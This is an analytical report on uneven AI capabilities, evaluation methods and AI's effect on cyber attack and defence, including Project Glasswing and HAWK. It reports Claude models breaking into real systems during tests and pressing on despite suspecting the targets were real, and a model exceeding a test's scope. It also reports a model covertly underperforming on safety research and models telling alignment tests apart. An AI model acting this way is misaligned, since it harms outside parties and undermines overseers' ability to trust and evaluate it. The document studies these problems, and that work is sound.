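Morris and colleagues also describe a "Golem Problem", where a system has superhuman skill in a narrow field but lacks the common sense to use it safely. It might pursue a narrow objective without anticipating the consequences. Its poor judgement would make an accident more likely but a long campaign against humanity less likely. They call for research on how unevenness relates to real risks, since their case is theoretical.

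Morris and colleagues suggest that large changes in their unevenness index could be an early sign of trouble. In their example of two Google models, the index fell because the weaker skill had improved more. They associate improvement in a model's weakest skills with the ability to carry out complex plans. A sudden gain in hacking ability, by contrast, would usually raise the index. Since either a rise or a fall could be bad news, people would need to see the model's full range of skills to interpret the change.

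### Anthropic's early-warning threshold

AI research offers one test of the two arguments. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for handling dangerous capabilities, includes a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". As Cotra summarises the July 2026 version, Anthropic meets it when two things are true:

- The company observes or expects overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research.
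- The acceleration is plausibly due to AI doing the research, as opposed to more computing or other inputs.

In its public August report, Anthropic said AI had sped up its research substantially, though less than twofold. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic was less certain in the private version. It gave a central estimate just below 2 and thought this more likely to be too high than too low, but it also said "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

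METR read the private version and calculated from one of its leading indicators that progress had sped up 1.97 times. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". In its November review, METR agreed with Anthropic that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Anthropic said in a stock-market filing that month that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and Cotra thinks it already has.

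This partly supports the reassuring argument. An early-warning threshold is supposed to be crossed while the risk is still low, and this one may have been. The acceleration also appeared in benchmark scores, where it is easiest to measure.

But models came close to the threshold without being able to replace researchers. METR had warned about this possibility in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which covered Anthropic's February report. METR said the company's argument overlooked how much AI might speed up research before fully automating it. It also found that the staff survey Anthropic cited provided little evidence about overall risk, partly because the sample was small, and it asked for more leading indicators. In November, there was still no fully automated researcher to serve as a first warning.

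Mowshowitz notes that the specialists at METR had not expected substantial acceleration either. He also points out that someone who looked only at released models could attribute the acceleration to a single jump when the Mythos models arrived. That explanation no longer fits well once unreleased models are included, and the estimated acceleration rises from about 1.7 times to 1.9 times, so the clearest evidence was inside the company.

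The warning also took a long time to come out. In his post *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz complains that the August report covered events only up to 15 July, a gap that would have seemed fine a year earlier. METR's review appeared 113 days after that date. The length of work that models can finish now doubles in about the same time, so when the public learned that the July models might have crossed the threshold, the newest models could probably handle work about twice as long as those models could.

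Some delay is unavoidable when the warning sign is a rate of progress. Suppose a capability index normally rises 10 points a year, and each model's score could easily be 5 points too high or too low. If progress doubles, the index will be only 5 points above the old trend after six months, which one lucky score could explain. After a year it will be 10 points above, which is much harder to attribute to luck. More models and more precise scores would shorten the delay, but companies would still have to set the threshold low enough to allow for the delay that remains.

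On balance, the case supports the worrying argument about timing, but not about how much harm had become possible. The warning came before any catastrophe, but METR published its assessment 13 months after October 2025, when it says the faster pace began.

### Models that broke into real systems

Hacking tests in 2026 gave more direct evidence of what happens when a model has a strong skill but weak judgement. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' computers. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. The models ran without the safeguards Anthropic puts on released versions.

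The models discounted evidence that the systems were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. Anthropic judged this behaviour misaligned but found no attempt to hide it. According to Open Magazine's *CLAUDE FOUND THE INTERNET*, 15 systems downloaded malicious software that one model had uploaded, and an older model carried on after suspecting its target was real.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a separate incident that did not involve a false belief about internet access. The UK AI Security Institute asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a piece of protected data from a simulated network, and deliberately left the internet on. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the test's scope in ways that affected real people and organisations.

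These cases look a lot like the Golem Problem. The models were good enough at hacking to get into real systems but poor at responding to signs that they should stop. Nobody had to help them do harm, so, contrary to the reassuring argument, their weak judgement did not keep people in control.

Poor judgement may not be the whole cause. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic blames its own operational security, the models' motivated reasoning, and their willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. A model that suspects a target is real and attacks it anyway has noticed the problem. Better judgement would help it understand the situation, but might not make it care about the right thing. If so, a model with more even capabilities and the same tendencies could be more dangerous.

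Training on checkable tasks could encourage such tendencies. A checker for this kind of challenge can easily confirm that the model found the right data. Unless its designers add further checks, it will give full marks whatever method the model used. Anthropic has evidence linking flawed training environments to some recent misbehaviour, but that evidence does not establish that they caused these break-ins.

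The incidents also show that a warning sign can go unnoticed in the records for months. Anthropic found the first three by scanning about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which it thought models might have reached the internet. The scan missed some transcripts, and the company didn't find the fourth incident, from January, until August. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An automatic first stage flagged 9.2 million of them, or about 2%, for Claude to review. The wider search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

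The January incident involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. If Anthropic had noticed the incident then, it could have checked its test environments before giving later models similar challenges. Anthropic had also described both of the models' bad tendencies in earlier system cards, the documents it publishes about new models. So the company had some warning of how the models might behave, but it had not made its tests secure enough to contain them.

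A defender of the reassuring argument could reply that everything happened during tests, that Anthropic notified the affected parties, and that it has since changed its practices. The UK result also suggests that some bad behaviour is easy to find in the right conditions. A model that misbehaves in nine of 43 runs has about a 90% chance of misbehaving at least once in ten more. However, those conditions included real internet access, which the institute no longer provides as standard. This makes its tests safer but means they can no longer show directly what a model would do on the real internet.

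### Which signs would come first

Some useful indicators rose well before anyone could measure faster progress. According to Anthropic's own records, code merged per engineer stayed constant from 2021 to 2024, began to climb in 2025 when Claude started running code, and climbed faster in 2026. Claude's share of the company's code was a few percent in early 2025 and is now above 80%. However, more code does not necessarily mean better research, and Claude's share has little room left to rise.

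Time horizons are also becoming less useful for measuring the most capable models. The Decoder reported that when METR tested Claude Mythos Preview, only five of its 228 tasks were 16 hours or longer, so METR could not give precise estimates beyond that length. METR has since added longer tasks, but Kinniment and colleagues still say the capabilities that matter for AI research are getting harder to measure.

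A better warning system would combine checkable and hard-to-check tasks. METR (2026) did this on a small scale before the release of Claude Mythos 5.1. It tested the model with a contest in training a small model quickly, an open-ended research task and a test of conceptual reasoning. METR had ten working days of access and relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks. Repeating the same tasks on every major model, including unreleased ones, would show whether judgement was catching up with performance on checkable tasks.

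Comparing the pace of progress with scores for judgement would be most informative. If the pace doubled while judgement barely improved, Greenblatt's view would look best. If both rose quickly, Anthropic's case for a short lag would be stronger. Rising scores on coding tests would not help tell the views apart, because all three predict them. The table shows what each view implies for seven indicators, though the views' supporters have not made all of these predictions.

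| Indicator | If the lag is long | If the lag is short | If checkable skill is enough | How early it would show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores on coding and hacking tests | Rise fast | Rise fast | Rise fast | Early, until models outgrow the tests |
| Code merged per engineer | Rises | Rises | Rises | Very early, but it says little about the quality of research |
| Research judgement, scored with partial credit | Rises slowly | Rises steadily, perhaps a year or two behind coding | Rises slowly until faster research improves it | Possibly a year or more before AI can direct research |
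| How often researchers overrule a model's plans | Stays high for major decisions | Falls quickly | Falls slowly, while models test many more ideas | Before full automation, but only companies can see it |
| General floor across many kinds of work | Rises slowly, as models gain experience of each job | Rises quickly | Rises slowly at first, then faster | Before a model can carry out complex plans alone |
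| Pace of progress, including unreleased models | Speeds up mainly on checkable tests | Speeds up for judgement too | Speeds up while judgement is still poor | Late, perhaps a year after the change begins |
| Unauthorised actions during tests | Continue while hacking skill outruns judgement | Become rarer, if better judgement makes models more careful | Continue until judgement improves | After a model has the dangerous skill, and sometimes months after the event |

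## What it means for evaluations

If a program can score a task in seconds, evaluators can easily use the task in a benchmark, and AI companies can use the same program to reward a model over millions of practice attempts. Standard benchmarks therefore tend to overrepresent the work at which AI improves fastest.

### How a benchmark can overstate progress

Suppose a model scores 90 out of 100 on checkable tasks and 40 on hard-to-check ones. If 80% of a benchmark's tasks are checkable, the model's overall score is

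0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 40 = 80

A job might consist of 30% checkable work and 70% hard-to-check work. At that job, the same model would score

0.3 × 90 + 0.7 × 40 = 55

An employer who relied on the benchmark would overestimate the model by 25 points, even though both original scores are accurate. The benchmark can also exaggerate progress. The table adds made-up scores for the previous year, when the model was much worse at checkable tasks and slightly worse at the others.

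| | Checkable tasks | Hard-to-check tasks | Benchmark | Job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A year ago | 70 | 36 | 63 | 46 |
| Now | 90 | 40 | 80 | 55 |
| Change | +20 | +4 | +17 | +9 |

Later, the benchmark can instead understate how much more useful the model is becoming. Once the model scores 100 on checkable tasks, a 10-point improvement on the hard-to-check ones adds only 2 points to its benchmark score but 7 to its score on the job.

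Claims that AI progress has sped up may not apply equally to all skills. Epoch AI found an acceleration on three measures but warns that they mostly cover programming and mathematics. It found no acceleration on WeirdML V2, a test in which models can't use outside tools. This may be because developers have not focused their recent reinforcement learning on that setup, though Epoch AI also had little early data for the test.

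Measuring real work instead would avoid this bias but introduce another. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Cotra and the computer scientist Narayanan discuss a proposal to track the share of live software issues on GitHub that AI solves. Cotra points out that people would soon use AI for every issue it could solve, leaving only the ones it couldn't. AI could then improve a great deal while its success rate on the remaining issues stayed flat. Narayanan expects jobs to change in the same way, with people concentrating on whatever AI can't yet do. OpenAI's figures for its own staff's work could also understate progress if staff give the agents harder tasks as the agents improve.

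### Code that passes tests but that maintainers reject

Even when a task has an automatic check, passing it may not be enough to finish the job. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark, contains 500 real problems from 12 open-source software projects. For each problem, a model changes the project's code, and a program tests whether the change works. METR (2026) studied whether maintainers of such projects would accept the changes that pass.

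METR paid four maintainers from three of the projects to review 296 changes written by five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025. Because maintainers can be inconsistent, METR also gave them 47 changes that people had written and the projects had already accepted. It didn't tell them which changes came from AI. The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human-written changes, so METR treated 68% as a perfect score. A model with 34% of its changes accepted would score 34/68, or 50%.

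Even with this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI changes that passed the tests. The models' scores averaged 24 percentage points lower when maintainers judged the changes than when tests did, or 35 points lower without the adjustment. Some rejected changes were wordy or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke another part of the program or failed to fix the original problem. These failures are more serious because the tests should have caught them.

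To check whether the maintainers were just being fussy about finishing touches, METR also counted a change as successful if maintainers rated it more than 80% of the way to being acceptable, as they did for about 85% of the human changes. The models' scores by this standard were still only about half their test scores.

A better objection is that each model had only one attempt, while a human developer would normally get comments and revise the code. METR thinks better prompting could fix many of the problems, and does not claim the models were incapable of producing acceptable code. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is now more than a year old, and many Anthropic staff think Claude's code has improved considerably since then. Today's rejection rate may therefore be much lower.

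The study can't show whether the gap between test scores and maintainers' scores is growing. The maintainers' scores rose about 10 points a year more slowly than the test scores, but this difference fell to 4 points a year, with a standard error of 12, when METR included only models that had been the best available at release.

In an earlier comparison, METR's own staff reviewed one model's work on 18 larger tasks. The average change was over 500 lines, compared with about 17 in the maintainers' study. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* says that performance drops substantially when people judge the whole result instead of relying on automatic scoring. METR considers the maintainers' study more reliable because real maintainers reviewed the code without knowing who had written it. Even so, results from 17-line changes are weak evidence about projects that take months,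 where tests can miss much more.

Automatic tests can also be too strict. OpenAI found that tests from open-source projects sometimes reject valid solutions, because the developers wrote them to confirm one particular change. This was rare in METR's sample. Maintainers reviewed 31 AI changes to 27 problems that had failed the tests, and found that the tests had wrongly rejected a solution to only one problem.

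How a model's work is judged also has a large effect on its time horizon. METR estimated Claude Sonnet 4.5's 50% time horizon at about 50 minutes using test results and about 8 minutes using maintainers' judgments. Both estimates are rough because most problems in SWE-bench Verified take people similar amounts of time.

### Why time horizons are harder to measure

To estimate a time horizon, METR runs a model six times on each task and fits a curve that relates its success rate to how long the task takes a skilled person. A standard form of this curve is

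p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the time a person needs to complete a task, p(t) is the model's chance of success, and b controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon h is the value of t at which the chance of success is 50%.

Fitting a curve to estimate the task length at which a model succeeds 50% of the time, its time horizon, works well when the model succeeds at many tasks and fails at many others. The best models now succeed at most of METR's older tasks, so the curve may not fall to 50% until far beyond the longest of them. Suppose a model completes 80% of 4-hour tasks and seven out of ten 16-hour tasks. A curve through those two points gives a time horizon of 141 hours. If the model had failed one more of the 16-hour tasks, its time horizon would be 28 hours. This is why METR could not give precise estimates above 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview.

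The choice of tasks matters even for weaker models. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Its average success rate was therefore about 50%, but it would rise to 62.5% if half the tasks were ones GPT-5 always solved and a quarter were ones it always failed. There is no agreed way to choose the right mixture.

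METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) shows how much changing the tasks can change the estimates. METR expanded its collection from 170 tasks to 228 and revised or removed some of the old ones. Its time horizon estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, while its estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%. Time horizons since 2023 had doubled every 165 days when measured on the old tasks, but every 131 days on the new ones. At those rates, they would grow 4.6-fold or 6.9-fold in a year. The confidence intervals overlap, and METR re-estimated only some of the models, but extending the two trends for several years would produce very different forecasts.

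The human times are uncertain too. METR expected 31 tasks in the expanded collection to take people at least eight hours, but had timed people on only five of them. According to Faisal, most of the human times in the November 2026 update are also estimates. The people METR hires know less about a task than someone who does similar work every day, so they probably take longer.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, by the pseudonymous writer ErnestScribbler (2026), tested how much this uncertainty matters. METR averages only the successful human attempts, which leaves out people who ran out of time or gave up. Accounting for failed attempts raised models' time horizons by 28% to 47%. A consistent error in the human times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the doubling time never changed by more than 10%, because an error that affects all tasks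 equally raises or lowers the whole curve without changing its slope.

That is reassuring about the trend, except that long tasks would look shorter than they are if METR gave its hardest tasks to its most skilled people. ErnestScribbler did not have the data to test for this.

Doubling the time horizon may also be harder at some task lengths than at others. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed METR's 228 tasks using results from 26 AI systems. Tasks that take people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take two minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Outside the range of 2 to 30 minutes, difficulty rose fairly steadily with the logarithm of human time, so this is a bigger problem for comparisons with early models than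 for comparisons between recent ones.

Longer tasks would help, but they are expensive. If three people each attempted 20 tasks that took a month of full-time work, METR would have to pay for about 9,600 hours, or more than four and a half years of one person's work. Some attempts would fail and yield no completion time. METR could use estimated times instead, as it often does, but then the results would depend on how well its staff can estimate how long such tasks take.

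### Testing skills that are hard to judge

Longer tasks alone would not measure research judgement, because evaluators would still need a way to score the results. Narayanan complains that people usually choose between "pure benchmarks or pure vibes" and neglect everything in between. Evaluators could use several methods that fall between the two, and they would learn more by combining them because the methods have different weaknesses.

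In a blind comparison, experts see work by a model and work by a person and choose the better piece without knowing which is which. This needs no answer key, and it can cover qualities that nobody thought to list in advance. But experts make mistakes, as METR's maintainers did when they rejected a third of the changes their own projects had accepted. Suppose a model's research plan really is better than the human's in 70% of pairs, but each expert picks the better plan only 75% of the time. The model will then win only

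0.7 × 0.75 + 0.3 × 0.25 = 60%

of comparisons. An evaluator would need about 50 pairs to distinguish a 70% win rate from guessing, but at 60% the number rises to about 200, as on TASTE. If each comparison took two hours, 200 would take an expert ten working weeks.

More comparisons reduce the effect of random mistakes but not of mistakes that experts share. If most experts in a field dismiss an unusual idea that would have worked, a model will keep losing comparisons for suggesting it. This becomes a bigger problem as models approach or pass the experts' level. Keeping the comparison blind is also hard, because experts may recognise a model's style.

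Partial-credit lists need less expert time for each attempt, as do the written criteria developers use in training. They can also show progress that a pass-or-fail score would hide, as in the experiment with 14 requirements. But each task needs a new list, and that list may miss an unexpected strength or flaw.

A published list can also become training material, and a model could learn to satisfy it with padding, as in the earlier example of research proposals. The selection effect would then return, because the test would measure the part of the skill that developers had made checkable. Evaluators can reduce this risk by keeping the list secret and asking experts to judge a sample of the highest-scoring work without seeing it.

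Evaluators can also wait to see how the work turns out. Only this method could show that a model had better judgement than the experts. But suppose 20% of the research projects that people choose succeed, compared with 30% of those a model chooses. An evaluator would need about 290 projects from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. If the projects took two years, the model would be badly out of date by the time they finished.

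Old projects are quicker to use, because evaluators already know how they ended. The model can predict from each proposal whether the project succeeded. But the results may be in its training data, so evaluators would need unpublished projects or ones that finished after that data ended. They would also have no results for proposals that nobody funded.

Randomised experiments, such as METR's pilot with a fine-tuning script, give faster results, and Cotra and Narayanan both support such studies. The experiments measure how much a model helps in practice, after accounting for any time people lose to its bad suggestions. But they need many paid participants, and someone still has to judge the results if the work is open-ended.

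With any of these methods, a model may do poorly because it is unwilling rather than unable. OpenAI reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026) that GPT-6 Astra did worse work on some safety research without saying so. Disguising a test's purpose might help, but METR's *Notes* describe research suggesting that this is getting harder. Investigators looked at 19 alignment tests and 36 capability tests and found that recent models are increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart.

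### Reporting a profile instead of one score

Evaluators can publish the results for each skill separately, whatever methods they use. In the example at the start of this section, an employer could work out from the separate scores of 90 and 40 that the model would score 55 at the job, but not from the benchmark score of 80 alone.

Morris and colleagues compare three ways to divide up a model's skills. A list of mental abilities, such as memory and reasoning, can be as short as ten to twenty items, but it may not predict how well a model does real work. Practical skills, such as writing and coding, are easier for users to understand, but one European database lists about 14,000 of them. A profile based on how people already use AI would reflect AI's effects on the economy but miss uses that are not yet common.

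The human scores in a profile can come from average adults or experts. A model might beat the average adult at finding security flaws and still be far worse than a professional. Morris and colleagues suggest that expert scores are more useful for skills that affect safety or the economy. But expert scores may be least reliable on work that is hard to check.

A profile could also include reliability, which Narayanan wants evaluators to measure separately from capability. An AI travel agent that books the wrong flight once in 20 attempts may be less useful than a research assistant that makes mistakes just as often, because the user can correct a draft more easily than a booking. High reliability is difficult to establish, because even if a model completed 300 independent tasks without a mistake, an evaluator could be only about 95% confident that its failure rate was below 1%.

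Morris and colleagues also recommend comparing a model's measured strengths and weaknesses with those its users experience. If users find it much weaker at a skill than its test scores suggest, they may not know how to get good work from it, or the test may not resemble their work. Evaluators could find out which by giving the same real tasks to people skilled at using the model. If they also got poor results, the test would need to change.

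## What it means for attack and defence

It is usually easy to check whether an attack on a computer system has worked, but much defensive work is harder to check. If AI improves fastest at tasks that are easy to check, it may help attackers before it helps defenders, at least in fields where attack is this much easier to check than defence.

### Checking an attack and checking a repair

A vulnerability is a flaw in a program that lets someone do something they shouldn't be able to, such as read another person's messages. An exploit is code that takes advantage of one. Exploits suit reinforcement learning very well. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) describes a benchmark of 898 real flaws, in which a model passes if its exploit retrieves a secret piece of text and a second model confirms that the exploit used the right flaw.

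A defender who learns of the same flaw has to repair it, avoid breaking anything else, and get everyone who uses the program to install the repair. Checking for side effects is harder than checking that the exploit has stopped working, because tests cover only some of what users rely on. The maintainers in METR's study would have rejected about half of the AI changes that passed such tests. Installation also depends on other people, and a hospital may put off an update for weeks if it can't risk its equipment failing.

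Evaluators find attacks easier to score too. Epoch AI collected about 15 computer security benchmarks, and only one focused explicitly on defence. It tests whether models can write rules for detecting attacks, not whether they can repair programs.

With made-up but plausible numbers, suppose AI makes both sides ten times faster at finding flaws and also makes attackers ten times faster at writing exploits:

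| Step | Days without AI | Days with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker finds the flaw | 100 | 10 |
| Attacker writes an exploit | 10 | 1 |
| **Attacker is ready** | **110** | **11** |
| Defender finds the flaw | 100 | 10 |
| Defender confirms and repairs it | 20 | 20 |
| Users install the repair | 30 | 30 |
| **Users are safe** | **150** | **60** |

The defender finishes 90 days sooner, but the attacker finishes 99 days sooner, so users are exposed for 49 days instead of 40. Repairs and installation still take 50 days, which limits how much faster the defender can finish (Amdahl's law).

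An attacker needs only one flaw. If a program has 50 and its developers repair 45, an attacker with a 20% chance of finding each of the other five has a 67% chance of finding at least one. If the developers repair 49, the chance falls to 20%. The last few repairs can therefore greatly reduce the risk, but developers can't easily tell how many flaws remain.

Breaking into one program is only part of most attacks. The attacker also has to choose a target, move through its network unnoticed, and make use of what's there. Some of this takes judgement, and a failed attempt can alert the people who run the network. But models are improving at long attacks too. The UK AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model improved significantly on simulated attacks with many steps. Each step in a simulation shows fairly quickly whether it worked,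 so this is still checkable work. The results are weaker evidence about attacks on a network whose owners are watching and can respond.

### What defenders have that attackers lack

Companies can search their own source code for flaws before they release it, and their test suites show whether a repair has broken something. Attackers often have neither the code nor the tests, although anyone can read open-source code.

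Defenders can also use the attacker's check, which is whether an exploit works. A person may need hours to assess a report of a possible flaw, but a working exploit proves that the flaw is real. Epoch AI thinks this is partly why Claude Mythos Preview, which is unusually good at hacking, raises few false alarms. Good exploit writers therefore help defenders decide which flaws to repair, though they don't repair them.

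Developers of a powerful model can give defenders access to it first. In the example above, a head start of 49 days would be enough to protect users. But a head start only works if defenders use the time and no other developer releases an equally capable model in the meantime.

The most complete defence is a proof. A common flaw lets a program write data past the end of the memory set aside for it. A proof can rule this out for every possible input, not just the thousands that testing might cover. In 2009 researchers in Australia completed a machine-checked proof that seL4, the core of a small operating system, behaves as its specification requires. The proof covered about 8,700 lines of C code and took roughly 20 person-years.

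Hardly anybody could afford one at that price. But finding a proof is the kind of checkable work that AI now excels at, so the price could fall a long way. Proofs would give defenders a check as fast and definite as the attacker's. It would also be stronger, because a proof rules out a whole class of flaws, while an exploit reveals only one.

A proof shows only that software meets its specification, so it won't rule out a way of leaking data that the specification leaves out. Most existing software also has no specification, and developers would have to rewrite a lot of it before they could prove much about it. For the next few years, most defenders will therefore depend on finding and repairing flaws one at a time.

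### Project Glasswing

Anthropic tried the head start with Mythos Preview, which it announced on 7 April 2026. It kept the model from the public and gave it to organisations that build or maintain important software, through a programme called Project Glasswing. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, a policy analysis, calls this approach "differential access".

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from 22 May, reports that Anthropic and about 50 partners had found more than ten thousand software flaws of high or critical severity. Several partners were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model.

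Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects itself, and here the repairs fell far behind:

| Stage reached by 22 May 2026 | Flaws rated high or critical |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview flagged them | 6,202 |
| People assessed them | 1,752 |
| People confirmed them as real | 1,587 |
| People confirmed them as real and serious | 1,094 |
| Anthropic reported them to maintainers | 530 |
| Maintainers repaired them | 75 |

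The count of reported flaws includes some that Anthropic passed on at the maintainers' request without fully assessing them. People had assessed 28% of the model's serious findings, and maintainers had repaired 14% of those they knew about. Anthropic says that software security used to be limited by how fast people could find flaws and is now limited by how fast they can verify, disclose and repair them. Serious flaws took an average of two weeks to repair, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down.

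It was early to judge in May, since Anthropic allows maintainers 90 days before it makes a flaw public. That reason was weaker by November. *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by the security company VulnCheck, counts 37,966 findings of all severities in Anthropic's public record, of which maintainers had fixed 217. Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings since September and recorded only 15 more fixes. VulnCheck also notes that the maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports, which fits badly with the 94.2% accuracy that Anthropic gives for its findings.

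These figures make the backlog look worse than it is. Anthropic said in May that it was probably missing some repairs that maintainers made without announcing them. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) points out that outsiders can see only the open-source part of the programme, so when Microsoft or Cisco quietly repairs its own software, the repair doesn't appear in the record. This makes Glasswing hard to assess from outside. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (2026) makes the same complaint and objects to Anthropic asking people to trust it without the details.

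Anthropic's other figures suggest that staffing explains much of the delay. In three weeks, companies repaired over 2,100 flaws in their own code using a publicly available Claude model, which was weaker than the one that found the open-source flaws. Anthropic attributes the faster repairs largely to the companies' ability to fix their own code directly, while open-source repairs usually wait for volunteers. If repairs were slow mainly because they are hard to check, the companies should have been slow too.

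The volunteers are short of time. The security team for a large group of JavaScript projects stopped work for almost three weeks from 17 September (Gascón, 2026, *Newsletter #017*), but still published a record 34 vulnerabilities that month. In a pilot, Microsoft and GitHub did more of the work before contacting maintainers, cutting thousands of raw AI findings down to 99 checked reports for six projects (Wolf and Cochran, 2026, *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*).

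Publishing a repair can help attackers for a while. In an open-source project, the new code is usually public before most users have installed it, and anyone who compares it with the old code can see what was wrong. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) reports Anil Madhavapeddy's argument that AI agents can turn clues like this into working exploits, so keeping a flaw secret until a repair is ready protects users less than it did. The attacker in the example would then skip the ten days of searching and need only one day.

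### How much better the model was at each half

Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence on Mythos Preview in June and reached different conclusions about the model's ability to exploit flaws and its ability to find them. Epoch combined the benchmarks into one index, on which Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months). OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead.

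The gain in finding flaws was less clear. In April, 21 large organisations reported 142% more serious vulnerabilities than their 2025 level, and in May 262% more, but they were also searching much harder. Glasswing offered up to $100 million in free use of the model, and older models might have found many of the same flaws for that money. In curl, which its maintainers had already searched with other AI tools, Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms.

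This result isn't enough to show that the forecast came true and AI pulled ahead at exploits, the half of the job that has the better check. Epoch AI found no benchmark for discovery that could still tell the best models apart, so it could measure a jump in exploits but had no good way to measure one in discovery. The result does help estimate how long a head start lasts. If other developers kept to the old trend, they would have matched Mythos Preview around November 2026, when maintainers had recorded repairs for fewer than one in a hundred of the open-source findings.

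There had been no wave of attacks by then. VulnCheck knew of 442 published vulnerabilities whose discovery was credited to Anthropic, and attackers had exploited two of them. That is mildly reassuring, although the count excludes flaws that attackers found for themselves. But *Cyber chief*, published by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre in November, warns of AI-powered attacks on the country's critical infrastructure within two years.

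### Weaknesses in the mathematics of encryption

Most of these flaws are programming mistakes. Cryptography, the mathematics that keeps data private and proves who sent it, can also fail because the method itself is weak, and then even a program without mistakes gives no protection.

An attack on a cryptographic method can be very easy to check by choosing a secret key, running the attack and seeing whether it recovers the key. The method's designers have no comparable way to check that it is secure. They can sometimes prove that breaking it would require solving a certain mathematical problem, but they usually can't prove that the problem is hard. Their main evidence is that many clever people have tried and failed.

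HAWK, a digital signature scheme for proving who sent a message, had passed that test for two years. It was a candidate for a US standard meant to withstand quantum computers. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how Mythos Preview, with occasional guidance from one researcher, found a much better attack in about 60 hours for roughly $100,000. The expected number of steps needed to break the smallest version fell from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. Larger versions remained impractical to break, but they would need keys twice as long to be as secure as their designers had intended.

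The agents' judgement was not especially good. One dismissed the key idea as infeasible before another made it work. In a separate project on AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind, the model kept giving up because it thought there was nothing left to find, and a researcher had to tell it several times to aim higher. Mistakes like these do little harm when testing an idea takes little effort.

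In the AES project, the model took a week to find a faster attack on a weakened version of the cipher, and two researchers then needed nearly a month to convince themselves that it was right. They couldn't test the attack by running it, because it needs 2¹⁰⁵ encrypted messages. But an attack that nobody can run does no direct harm. The attacks that matter most to the public are generally ones that somebody can run, and those are easier to check.

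Nobody had deployed HAWK, so its designers could protect everyone simply by withdrawing it. They did so the day after Anthropic published the attack, according to The Hacker News (2026).

### The November lattice papers

HAWK depends on lattices, regular grids of points in many dimensions, and so do the new US standards meant to replace much of today's encryption. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published four more papers on lattices. One describes an attack, and the other three support the security of some kinds of lattice system.

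The attack needs a large quantum computer and applies to lattices with extra structure, which the US standards use for efficiency. It is "quasi-polynomial", which means that the number of steps it takes grows much more slowly than for earlier attacks as n, one measure of the lattice's size, increases. That doesn't make it faster at the sizes people use. For example, if an old attack takes 2^(n/2) steps and a new one takes 2^(20 × (log₂ n)²), the new one takes far fewer steps at n = 65,536 (2⁵¹²⁰ against 2³²⁷⁶⁸) but far more at n = 256 (2¹²⁸⁰ against 2¹²⁸).

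Those formulas are invented, but the real situation is similar. The two main standards keep n at 256. CIRG, a group of outside cryptographers, estimates in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that the attack would need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations against even their smallest versions. The group expects the attack to be improved soon but doesn't know whether that will make it practical. It recommends continuing to adopt the standards, at the highest security level each use allows, and developing alternatives based on different mathematics. NIST (2026), the US standards agency, said it remained confident in the standards. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, advises people who already use the standards to do nothing for now, since a rushed change could introduce mistakes.

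The other papers strengthen the theory behind lattices without the extra structure, and Anthropic also reported finding no better attack on them. CIRG counts this as meaningful evidence that these lattices are secure. The cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda takes some comfort even from the attack. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* (2026), he reasons that AI companies are evidently examining the new standards and that this attack was the best they could find.

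A failed search for weaknesses is better evidence of security if the search was likely to find them. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a method has a serious weakness. If a search that would find such a weakness 80% of the time finds nothing, the chance falls to about 5%. If the search would find it only 10% of the time, the chance is still about 18%. CIRG therefore asks AI companies to publish what they tried, which systems withstood the attacks and how much effort they spent on each. Models that are good at attacking could then give defenders a measured record of failed attacks, which they have lacked.

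### Encryption already in use

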